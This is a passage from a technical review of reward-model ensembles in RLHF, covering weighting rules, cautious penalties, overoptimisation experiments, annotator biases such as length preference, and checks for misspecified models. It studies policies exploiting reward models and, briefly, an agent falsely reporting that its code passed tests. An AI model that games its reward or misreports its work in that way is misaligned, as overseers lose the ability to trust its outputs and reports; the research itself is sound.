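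The assumption about the tails is the weak point. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one response in 10,000 by 10 points, the error variance is only 0.01, but the normal distribution in the theorem's condition would need a variance of about 5.4, more than 500 times as much. A variance estimated from ordinary responses will usually miss such rare errors. The guarantee covers an adaptive search only if the condition holds at every step, and Afrin and Shihab note that the condition can fail when a policy is training against the reward.

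Their experiment with actual models comes closest to testing different weights. They used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, after setting any weights on separate problems. Only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32, so no selection rule could have scored higher than 44.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
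| CARE, which tries to remove influences common to several judges | 11 |
| Equal weights | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Covariance-based weights | 13 |

None of the rules differed reliably from equal weights in the number of correct choices. Using only the best single model did worst, and exponential weights approach that rule as held-out data accumulate. The best single model also overstated the quality of its chosen answers by 0.104 more than the equally weighted average did (95% interval 0.067 to 0.144). Covariance-based weights were the only alternative to equal weights that did not increase the overstatement.

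The experiment was small, and the 360-million-parameter language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the results can't rule out a useful advantage for some weights. They do support averaging, since the five reward models together chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average.

### Does caution backfire?

A cautious approach could also have costs later in training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative initial training led to more exploitation of the reward afterwards. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three settings of its parameter $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then optimised each version against the average of three reward models and measured its true performance on school mathematics problems. Their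 measure of cumulative damage rose with $\beta$:

| $\beta$ in the initial training | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

"Conservative" here refers to the initial DPO training. The later stage used the plain mean, so the experiment does not test the minimum or a variance penalty.

Its evidence on the narrower question is also weak. The KL penalty in the later stage also increased with $\beta$, so the damage cannot be attributed to the initial training alone. The damage measure divides the changes in learned and true reward by their respective starting values, then adds up the gap between them only over periods when the learned reward was ahead. With the lowest $\beta$, this gap reached −3 million, which suggests division by a number close to zero.

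Sahoo and colleagues explain this by arguing that a higher $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to genuinely improve. But the derivation in their appendix shows variety increasing with $\beta$, and the measured differences were tiny. A developer might reasonably check how varied a policy's responses are before optimising it, but these three runs are not a good reason to avoid cautious reward rules.

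### Using the weights in a cautious rule

Predictive-fit weights and cautious rules are compatible. A natural combination replaces the equal weights in the variance penalty with $w_j$:

$$R_\kappa(x,y)=\bar r_w-\kappa\sum_j w_j\,(r_j-\bar r_w)^2,\qquad \bar r_w=\sum_j w_j\,r_j.$$

Suppose three models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They give one response rewards of 3, 3 and −1, and a second response a reward of 2 each. The weighted mean is 2.2 for the first response and 2 for the second. The rewards for the first response have a weighted variance of 2.56, so with $\kappa=0.5$ its cautious reward is 0.92. The models agree on the second response, so its cautious reward stays at 2 and it ranks higher.

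The rule stops working if one model has nearly all the weight. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first response has a mean of 2.96 and a variance of 0.16. Its cautious reward is 2.88, and it wins easily although the third model scores it at −1. For two models whose rewards differ by $d$, the weighted variance is $w(1-w)d^2$. This is $0.25d^2$ with equal weights but only $0.0001d^2$ when one model has a weight of 0.9999. Exponential weights based on thousands of comparisons often reach such values, which nearly removes the penalty.

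One solution is to compute the mean with predictive-fit weights and the disagreement with equal weights, after excluding candidates that clearly predict badly. A model that adds little to the prediction can then still lower the reward of a suspicious response. When the leading candidates have similar scores, stacking and Pseudo-BMA+ also leave more disagreement to measure than plain exponential weights do.

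Another cautious rule comes from treating the reward itself as uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward with a distribution and derives a formula for the reward to optimise. One route is to assume the worst distribution near the estimated one, with a penalty for the KL distance between them. If the estimated distribution puts probability $w_j$ on model $j$'s reward, the standard solution is

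$$R_\tau(x,y)=-\tau\log\sum_j w_j\,e^{-r_j(x,y)/\tau}.$$

A large $\tau$ gives the weighted mean, and a value near zero gives the minimum over all models with positive weight. In between, if the models disagree only slightly, the result is close to the weighted mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the weighted variance. The formula therefore connects the three rules that Coste and colleagues tested.

$R_\tau$ also handles very unequal weights better than the variance penalty does, because it can never exceed $r_j+\tau\log(1/w_j)$ for any model $j$. A model with a weight of 0.0001 limits the reward to $9.2\tau$ above that model's score, so an extremely low score can still block a response. A weight of zero, which stacking often produces, removes this limit.

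Cautious rules also require the models' rewards to be on a common level for each prompt. Each model may add an arbitrary constant to all its rewards for a prompt. This constant does not affect how a weighted mean ranks the responses, but it can change which model provides the minimum, and it can widen the disagreement about one response while narrowing it about another. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this during training by adding a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each comparison close to zero. For existing reward models, the developer can sample several responses to the prompt from the starting policy and subtract each model's average reward on them from that model's rewards. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes a similar adjustment when it applies the worst-case rule to the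 rewards implied by DPO policies.

No form of this penalty can correct errors that the models share. With five models and an error correlation of 0.8, the expected variance between their rewards is $0.16\,\sigma^2$, while the error that remains after averaging has variance $0.84\,\sigma^2$. The penalty depends on the smaller part, which averaging has already removed. It helps to the extent that the mean reward tends to have larger errors on responses where the models disagree more.

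In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly assumes that the expected error stays below some increasing function of the disagreement between models and between annotators. The method greatly reduced exploitation in grid worlds and simulated robots, but Singha did not test it on language models. The list-like answers and overlong summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found are counterexamples to this assumption. The variance from a Laplace approximation does not depend on disagreement between separately trained networks, so it may detect some unfamiliar responses on which the models agree.

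### A direct test

To test whether predictive-fit weights let a policy improve further before its quality falls, researchers would need to apply several sets of weights to the same candidates and compare the gold reward at each KL distance. Coste and colleagues' set-up provides most of what this test requires.

The candidate sets should differ in how correlated their models' errors are. One set could contain five fine-tuning seeds of a single network, another five pretraining seeds, and a third five models of different sizes and families. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained networks, which would supply the first two sets. If each reward model is a low-rank adapter on its pretrained network, a Laplace approximation makes the PPIC computable. All candidates should train on the same labelled comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, and go through the same calibration.

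The main comparison would include these weights:

| Weights | Information used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | Baseline |
| PPIC | Each model's predictive fit to the training comparisons | Tests the method from lattice field theory |
| Stacking | All models' probabilities on held-out comparisons | Tests whether choosing the weights jointly helps |
| Logistic regression | All models' reward differences on the same held-out comparisons | Fits the averaged reward that the policy will optimise |
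| Covariance-based | Errors measured with the gold reward on separate prompts | Shows what better knowledge of the errors could achieve |

Researchers should use every set of weights in the same formula, a weighted average of the rewards, so that any difference in results comes from the weights. They could then repeat the comparison with a variance penalty. Including the best single model would also show what happens when one candidate gets all the weight.

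Best-of-n is the cheapest place to start. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Once every candidate and the gold model have scored the responses, testing another set of weights only means sorting them again. If $g_{(i)}$ is the gold reward of the response in position $i$, counting from the lowest combined reward, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is

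$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom Nn}\,g_{(i)},$$

where $N$ is the number of stored responses per prompt. This uses all of them for every value of $n$ and gives the whole curve at once.

The same scores can predict the result of ideal reinforcement learning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in gold reward $g$ from optimising $R$ with a KL penalty $\lambda$ equals a covariance over responses from the starting policy:

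$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\ \frac{e^{R/\lambda}}{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{R/\lambda}]}\right).$$

They propose using this to compare reward models without training a policy, and it works equally well for comparing weights. It becomes unreliable at small $\lambda$, where a few responses dominate the average. PPO also falls short of the ideal policy, so the test still requires PPO runs, with several KL penalties and at least three seeds for each set of weights.

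For each curve, researchers should report the highest gold reward, the KL distance at which it occurs and how far the reward falls afterwards. They should also repeat the procedure with newly trained candidates, because the weights vary between sets of training runs. Ten repetitions would give a standard error of about a third of the standard deviation between sets.

The ranking of weights could also depend on which model serves as the gold reward. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned measures of quality and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Using two gold models from different families would show whether the ranking changes, and human judges could compare a sample of responses from the final policies.

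If the candidates differ only in their fine-tuning seed, equal weights should do about as well as any others, and PPIC weights could do slightly worse by favouring one model because of noise. The mixed set is a better test of the proposal. If covariance-based weights beat equal weights there but PPIC weights don't, individual predictive fit lacks the information needed to choose good weights. If even covariance-based weights bring no improvement, all the candidates probably share the remaining errors, and the developer needs different candidates or new labels.

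## Whether the true model can be among the candidates when the target is human values

In a lattice calculation, the theory behind the data defines the particle's mass as a parameter of the correct fit form, so matching the process that produced the data also means finding the right mass. A reward model, by contrast, can match how annotators choose between responses and still assign rewards that differ from what people value, because choices also reflect haste, ignorance and habits of judgement. Held-out log scores, the PPIC and stacking measure only the match with the choices.

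### A perfect model of mistaken labels

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers, one of which is longer. They choose the longer answer 62% of the time because they mistake length for thoroughness, and they would admit the mistake if someone pointed it out. One candidate reward model, Q, scores only quality and gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. Another, L, adds half a point for the longer answer, which raises its chance to $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$. L describes exactly how the labels were produced, even though the annotators value only quality, which is what Q scores.

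L's expected lead is about 0.030 nats per comparison. With equal priors and a lead of that size, exponential weights give L about 95% of the weight after 100 comparisons and more than 99.9999% after 500. Stacking and the logistic regression on reward differences also converge to L, since no combination predicts better than the true process. This is the M-closed case, in which Bayesian model averaging works as intended, and more data increase the certainty in the wrong reward. An ideal optimiser then multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by 7.4 with a KL penalty of $\lambda=0.25$, and by 148 with $\lambda=0.1$.

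Real preferences about length are weaker and less regular. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports human preference data in which chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that annotators tended to favour the longer response when the lengths differed moderately, but the shorter one when they differed a lot. It is also unclear how much of the preference for longer responses is a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing the effect of length, notes that people often rate thorough answers higher and sometimes ask for them.

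Even a moderate bias can have a large effect after training if annotators share it. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds, enough to pick the favoured signature 73% of the time when two answers were equally good. After ordinary DPO training, a policy that had used both kinds of signature equally used the favoured kind 96% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple theoretical example of a reward that looks predictive in training but lowers the share of truly acceptable responses when optimised.

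More labels of the same kind would not help, and neither would more candidates, since Q was already in the set and lost. A developer who suspects a length bias could correct for it by hand, but this can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the learned reward while training a 3-billion-parameter policy. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty seems to have caused the change.

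Lamparth and colleagues also prove that such a correction can produce the same scores on a fixed set of responses whether it succeeds, moves the bias to another feature or lowers true quality. Developers therefore cannot always tell from those scores which outcome occurred, even if they know the true reward of every response in the set.

### How far a wrong model of the annotators can mislead

Every reward model depends on a model of the annotators, which usually assumes that they follow the reward apart from random noise. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how wrong the inferred reward can be if the model of the person is slightly wrong. They worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions, but the question also applies to reward models because choosing one of two answers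 is an action.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan begin with a case in which a small error in the human model causes a large error in the inferred reward. A person behaves almost exactly as assumed, except that under one particular reward they are slightly more likely to take precisely the actions that appear in the data. If actions are continuous, each of these spikes in probability can be so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But the observed actions fall on the spikes, so inference with the correct human model favours that reward, while inference with the assumed model favours a different one. The squared error in the reward parameters can then exceed half of its largest possible value, however close the two human models are. This requires a bias tailored to the data set, which the researchers think is unlikely in practice.

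Their more hopeful result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, which rules out such spikes. Let $\theta^*$ be the reward estimate under the correct human model and $\tilde\theta$ the estimate under the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb E_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big],$$

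where $\pi^*$ is how people act in situation $s$, $\tilde\pi$ is how the developer assumes they act, and $c$ is the minimum curvature. Halving the divergence between the human models halves the bound on the squared error.

In the length-bias example, the developer assumes unbiased annotators, but the real ones add 0.5 to the longer answer. If length has no true value, the divergence between the assumed and real annotator models is 0.030, and the curvature is at least 0.235 for length effects between 0 and 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.26, close to the actual squared error of $0.5^2=0.25$. However, the divergence has to be evaluated at the true reward, which the developer doesn't know. At the fitted reward, which adds 0.5 for length, the assumed model matches the choices perfectly. The developer therefore can't tell from a good predictive fit how large the bound is.

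In simulations where Hong, Bhatia and Dragan knew the true reward, the inferred reward improved steadily as the human model improved. The same was true for a lunar-landing game played by ten people. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming random noise could lead to very poor inferences, but that modelling the right type of irrationality was often enough, even at the wrong strength. These results are a good argument for studying annotators' errors directly. However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model of human behaviour without any misspecification unrealistic, so they work out exactly which departures from the standard models still leave the inferred reward correct.

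### Opposite values behind the same choices

Better models of human error run into a further problem, because different combinations of values and errors can explain the same choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an explanation of behaviour into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. If the pair $(p,R)$ explains someone's actions, so does $(-p,-R)$, in which the person wants the opposite and reliably picks what they want least.

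For a Bradley–Terry model, let $\beta$ measure how reliably choices follow the reward. Then

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,a)-r(x,b)]\big)=\sigma\big((-\beta)\,[(-r(x,a))-(-r(x,b))]\big).$$

If $r$ scores $a$ two points higher than the other response and $\beta=1$, both explanations predict that $a$ is chosen with probability 88%. They predict the same probabilities for every possible comparison, so each keeps its prior weight however many labels are collected. With equal priors, the combined reward is $\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12(-r)=0$ for every response, which gives the policy no training signal.

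Neil and Sitison note that if two candidate lattice models both contain the truth, they may share the weight, but their parameter estimates converge to the same value, so the average does too. A tie between them is therefore harmless. A tie between reward models may not be, because reward models with identical predictions can differ in every other respect.

Developers escape the reversed reward by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, a sensible assumption about people that no comparison supports. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a general preference for simple explanations can't replace it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and reversing both signs adds very little to the program. The simplest explanations also include absurd ones, for example that a person has no goals and merely follows fixed rules, or that they are perfectly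 rational and wanted exactly what they did. A realistic account has to specify when each bias operates and how strongly, which probably makes it longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally. The penalty in an information criterion also favours simplicity, so there is no reason to expect it to pick out the realistic account.

The same ambiguity affects the length bias, where, unlike with the reversed reward, both explanations are plausible. Ferrara and colleagues model annotator $k$ as adding a personal bias $\theta_k$ to the reward of every response with some attribute, such as being long. Suppose that length is worthless and that two annotators overrate long answers by 0.8 and 0.2. If long answers are instead worth 0.5 points and the biases are 0.3 and −0.3, every choice has the same probability as before. The labels therefore determine the differences between annotators'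 biases, as long as shared comparisons link the annotators, but not the average bias.

The choice between these explanations matters because optimisation amplifies only the part that counts as reward. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice "a normative decision" and by default keep the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model. On MultiPref, a data set with 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators, this default reduced how much ordinary DPO lengthened responses by about half, without lowering judged quality.

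The reward can also remain ambiguous because annotators see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) characterises this ambiguity, which remains even when the developer knows the exact probability of every choice. For example, suppose annotators read an agent's report that its code passed all tests, and think it is 90% likely to be true. A reward of 1 for a true report and −9 for a false one averages to zero, the same as a reward of zero for both. The annotators would make the same choices under either, but only the first gives the agent a reason to be honest. Showing them the test results would distinguish the two rewards, but any number of extra labels on the reports alone would not.

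Outside information of this kind, or an assumption about how people err, breaks these ties. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest treating errors as the result of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. If the preference for long answers disappeared when annotators had more time, it would count as a mistake under this assumption.

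### One reward for people who disagree

So far we have assumed that the annotators share the same values. When their values differ, a single reward has to merge them, and the developer may not realise how. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is.

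They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off users. The Pell Grant is a US subsidy for students from low-income families, so most users would rather read about something else. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 units. Users gain 3.2 units on average from the mention, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. A Bradley–Terry model reproduces this split exactly by scoring the answer with the grant 1.39 points lower.

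If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but every label would stay the same. Comparisons show which answer each person prefers, but not how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method of learning one reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, will rank answers wrongly by average benefit for some population. Taking an average also assumes that benefits to different people can be compared, which economists and philosophers have long disputed.

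The Bradley–Terry model instead learns a ranking by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each of the others. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses $a,b,c$ and 40% rank them $b,c,a$. Response $a$ beats each of the others 60% of the time. Response $b$ beats $a$ 40% of the time but always beats $c$, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward. The best-fitting model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer $b$ to $a$, but 60% actually prefer $a$.

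A candidate set of single reward functions doesn't include the process that produced these labels, so a richer set would help. A mixture of two reward functions, one for each group, predicts all three comparisons correctly, and stacking could recover the 60:40 split. But that split describes who happened to label the data, and a policy that gives everyone the same answer still needs a rule for weighing one group's interests against the other's. Weighting by predictive fit would give the larger group more influence, regardless of how much was at stake for the smaller one.

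The effect also appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, one trained only on the harmlessness labels in 4%, and one trained on both in 25%. They also trained a model that predicts a range of rewards for each response. Judging responses by the bottom of that range reduced the 25% to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was then 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both sets of labels.

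Even when annotators disagree, the learned reward ranks responses by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response and that variation meets some mild conditions. The grant example fails the first condition because the topic matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to the other. Annotators who understand the system can also distort the ranking deliberately, since under Borda count people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. A reward model that learned to predict these misreports would then receive more weight.

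### Values without a fixed answer

All these examples assume that each person has a definite preference between any two responses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this, drawing on philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang, who argue that some values have no common measure. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good.

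When two options are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other, but when they are incomparable it may not. Suppose that people split evenly between $a$ and $b$, and also between $b$ and a slightly improved version of $a$, called $a^+$, but 95% prefer $a^+$ to $a$. No reward function can reproduce this, because the two even splits require all three options to have the same reward, and people would then split evenly between $a$ and $a^+$ too. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts that 66% prefer $a^+$ to $b$, when only half do, and that 79% prefer $a^+$ to $a$, when 95% do.

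More labels would expose the misfit, and candidates with several scores per response could predict the choices better. However, the policy would still need a way to choose between $a^+$ and $b$, and the labels don't provide one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. They object to treating such a reward as a summary of everything a person values.

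People may also form their preferences only when asked. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for this view, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that the order of survey questions changes how people describe their own values. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer a blunt answer when the instructions ask which is more useful, but only 40% when they ask which is kinder. Pooling equal numbers of judgements from each gives 55%. A reward model can learn this figure to any precision, but the figure depends on the mix of instructions. A candidate that took the wording as an input would predict better, but the developer would then have to decide which wording to use when training the policy.

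*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inferring a utility function from behaviour recovers what people prefer overall, but not the separate values that generated those preferences or how those values depend on one another. This matters most for responses unlike those in the data, where two people who agreed on every earlier comparison for different reasons may disagree.

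Values that change over time are a more tractable problem. *The Specification Trap* (2025) observes that a reward model does not track changes in people's values between training runs. Suppose that 60% of annotators used to prefer a certain style and now only 40% do. A candidate that learned the old preference leads one that learned the new preference by an average of 0.081 nats on each old comparison and trails it by the same amount on each new one. With 10,000 old comparisons and 500 new ones, it is ahead by about 770 nats and receives essentially all the weight. The developer can help correct this by collecting new labels, and by weighting recent comparisons more heavily or scoring on them alone. The problem is harder when a person changes their mind after using the system, because someone then has to decide which view should count.

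### Replies in defence of the assumption

Lattice physicists also work without a true model. Their sums of exponentials always omit some terms, and Jay and Neil mention other theories they use that have, in principle, infinitely many unknown constants. But lattice physicists know from theory how the omitted terms shrink and that every candidate contains the same physical quantity, so adding terms refines the estimate without changing its meaning. A larger reward network may match the annotators' choices more closely, but nothing guarantees that its remaining errors about their values will shrink.

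A flexible network may still approximate the choices very well, especially if its inputs include the annotator, the wording of the question and both responses together. For prediction, that would largely answer the objections about cycles, disagreement and context. It would not resolve the problems of the length bias and the reversed reward, because those explanations already predict the choices perfectly.

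Another defence is that prediction needs no true model, which is right and is why stacking is useful in the M-open case. But whether prediction is enough depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that in inverse reinforcement learning, a wrong reward can be tolerated when the aim is only to imitate a person, but not when it is to know the person's preferences. A developer who wants a policy to write what annotators would choose is closer to imitation, and predictive-fit weights suit that aim as long as the policy stays near the data. Most developers, however, hope to produce answers that are better than annotators could write, and sometimes better than annotators can judge.

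The gold-reward experiments can't settle this, because they rest on the assumption that the labels reflect what people value. A method could do very well in such a test and still reinforce the annotators' mistakes.

The most practical defence is that a reward only has to rank the responses the policy will actually produce. If these are all about equally long, a length bias makes no difference. Even if lengths vary, the damage can be modest. Suppose quality and length are independent and normally distributed, and the reward counts a standard deviation of length half as much as a standard deviation of quality. Best-of-n sampling then achieves 89% of the improvement in quality the true reward would bring. With 64 samples, quality rises by 2.1 standard deviations instead of 2.3, and length rises by about one. For moderate optimisation, this is a good reason not to worry too much about a missing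 true model. The defence weakens as the policy moves further, because very long answers may be worse as well as longer.

### What could take the place of a theory

Physicists have a reason to believe that the remaining error is small, but none of these replies provides one. The bound from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan comes closest in form, but to use it, a developer would need to know how far annotators depart from the assumed model, given their true values.

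A theory of judgement errors could fill this gap if it predicted how an error shrinks as conditions improve. Suppose the bias towards length were a genuine preference plus a mistake inversely proportional to the time annotators spent on each pair. If the total effect were 0.5 points at two minutes and 0.3 at four, it would approach 0.1 with unlimited time, and only that 0.1 would count as a genuine preference. Physicists extrapolate to zero grid spacing similarly, using a curve derived from theory, but the inverse relationship assumed here is a guess. Some errors might even grow with time, if a long and misleading answer becomes more convincing on a second reading. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology, so a reliable curve may be a long way off.

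A substitute is easier to find when people can check the answer by other means. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. Its standard is that length alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. By this test, a reward model built on the language model DeBERTa favoured wordy answers, while some of the best current reward models overcorrected and penalised them. Researchers can measure these errors because the standard doesn't depend on annotators' preferences.

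For tasks without a correct answer, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing individual preferences with standards that the people affected have agreed on for a particular role, such as a general assistant. Annotators would judge whether a response meets a written standard, and a panel with more time could check a sample of their judgements. Developers could then estimate the labelling error, at least for that standard and that kind of response. People would still disagree about values, but they would do so while drafting the standard, when they can give their reasons and challenge other people's.

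## Detecting a missing model and acting on it

A developer without a theory of judgement errors can still look for signs that the candidate set lacks something important. They can use labels to detect that the candidates fail to match people's choices, but not that those choices are mistaken.

### Checking predictions on slices of the data

A model can have a good average log score and still make large errors on one kind of comparison. A posterior predictive check simulates labels from the fitted model and compares a summary of them with the same summary of the real labels. Nold and colleagues, who combined models of students' reading skills, ran these checks separately within groups of students.

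For preference data, a developer might take 400 held-out comparisons between a long and a short answer. If the combined forecast gives the longer answer a 55% chance each time, the simulated annotators will choose it about 220 times, with a standard deviation of 10. Fewer than one simulation in 1,000 would reach 252, so it would be a clear warning if the real annotators chose the longer answer that often. The same check works for topics and annotator groups. If the developer checks 40 topics or groups, about two will fall outside the central 95% of simulations by chance, so the threshold should be stricter when there are many checks.

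Nold and colleagues warn that these checks use the data twice, for fitting and for checking, so the choice of summary matters. In a Bradley–Terry model with length among the features of its last layer, a maximum-likelihood fit satisfies

$$\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,g_i=0,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of that choice and $g_i$ is the difference in length. On the training data, the overall effect of length therefore always looks right, even if the model is wrong about length on every single topic. Held-out comparisons avoid this, as do slices that combine length with topic.

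A failed check gives limited guidance on how to build a better model, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out. A pass can also mislead, because a reward model that perfectly reproduces the annotators' mistaken preference for length will pass on every slice.

### Comparing the penalty with the parameter count

The Takeuchi penalty is based on $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I)$, which equals the number of parameters $k$ if the model is correctly specified. A gap between the two is therefore a warning. The trace is impractical to compute for a whole network, but a developer can freeze the network, reduce its features to about 50 and fit a small last layer to comparisons the network has not seen. The two matrices are then

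$$J=\frac1N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,g_ig_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad I=\frac1N\sum_i (y_i-p_i)^2\,g_ig_i^{\mathsf T},$$

where $g_i$ now contains the differences in all 50 features. Recomputing the trace on labels simulated from the fitted model shows how far it varies by chance. If the layer has an informative prior, the developer should compare the trace with the effective number of parameters instead of $k$.

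If five of the 50 directions in parameter space depend only on comparisons like those in the earlier example, with a forecast of 95% and a 75 to 25 split, the trace rises from 50 to about 69.

Underconfidence lowers the trace. A direction for which the model predicts 75% and people agree 95% of the time adds 0.47 instead of 1, so about seven such directions would cancel one overconfident one. The developer should therefore look at the individual eigenvalues of $J^{-1}I$ as well as their sum. The check also misses a model that predicts 50% for everything, because $(y_i-p_i)^2$ and $p_i(1-p_i)$ are then both 0.25 and the trace equals $k$, even if the annotators follow a clear pattern that the features can't represent.

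### Disagreement that stops shrinking

In lattice calculations, if the averaged error stops shrinking as data accumulate, the set of fits may be incomplete. A developer can run a similar check on reward models by training the candidates on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons and measuring the variance between their rewards on a fixed set of responses. If this variance came only from limited data, it would roughly halve each time the data doubled. If the variances were 0.16, 0.10 and 0.07, they would fit $0.04+1200/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. This would suggest that a variance of 0.04 would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

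The uncertainty in an ordinary Bayesian posterior is no use for this check, because it shrinks even when the model is wrong. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, contrast this with how scientists reason. Measurements of the universe's expansion contradict the rate that the standard cosmological model predicts, and more measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists more confident in that model. McLatchie and colleagues propose choosing the distribution $Q$ over parameter values that minimises

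$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log P_Q(x_i)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n},$$

where $P_Q$ is the forecast averaged over $Q$ and $\Pi$ is the prior. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses the average of the logs in place of the log of the average, the same difference that separates the BPIC from the PPIC. As data accumulate, $Q$ concentrates on one parameter value if the model contains the truth. Under substantial misspecification, it settles on a mixture.

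For a finite candidate set, this method is stacking with a slight pull towards the prior weights. Stacking weights that remain divided after many labels are therefore a similar warning, although they may only reflect disagreement among annotators. Disagreement between rewards can also persist because of random seeds. Neither divided weights nor disagreement between rewards can reveal an error that all the candidates share.

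### Joint failures in an audit

To find shared errors, a developer needs judgements more reliable than the usual labels. In an audit, people with more time or better tools judge which of two responses is better, for example by running the code or checking the sources. The developer then counts the pairs on which every candidate reward model is wrong. Some of the responses should come from the optimised policy, since optimisation favours the candidates' shared errors.

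If five candidates were each wrong on 20% of 200 audited pairs and their errors were independent, we would expect all five to be wrong on the same pair only 0.06 times. Finding 18 such pairs would suggest either that the candidates share a fault or that those pairs are hard for any model. Reading the 18 pairs helps to distinguish these explanations, because a shared fault often has a visible pattern, like the list-style answers and overlong summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

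An audit only covers faults that the auditors can recognise, and a small one will miss rare failures. If 200 randomly chosen pairs contain no joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

### Weights that swing between samples

Developers can check whether the weights are stable by recomputing them on many bootstrap samples, keeping each annotator's comparisons together. If nearly all the weight goes to one candidate in some samples and to a different one in others, the true model may be missing from the candidate set.

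*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in two published analyses. One compared nine versions of a widely used macroeconomic model and gave a single version a probability of 0.99. Of 1,000 bootstrap samples, only 35% gave any version a probability above 0.99, and those samples favoured five different versions. The other used brain scans of 25 people to find which region receives the sound of speech. It gave one region a probability of 1.00, but a noticeable share of bootstrap samples conclusively favoured another.

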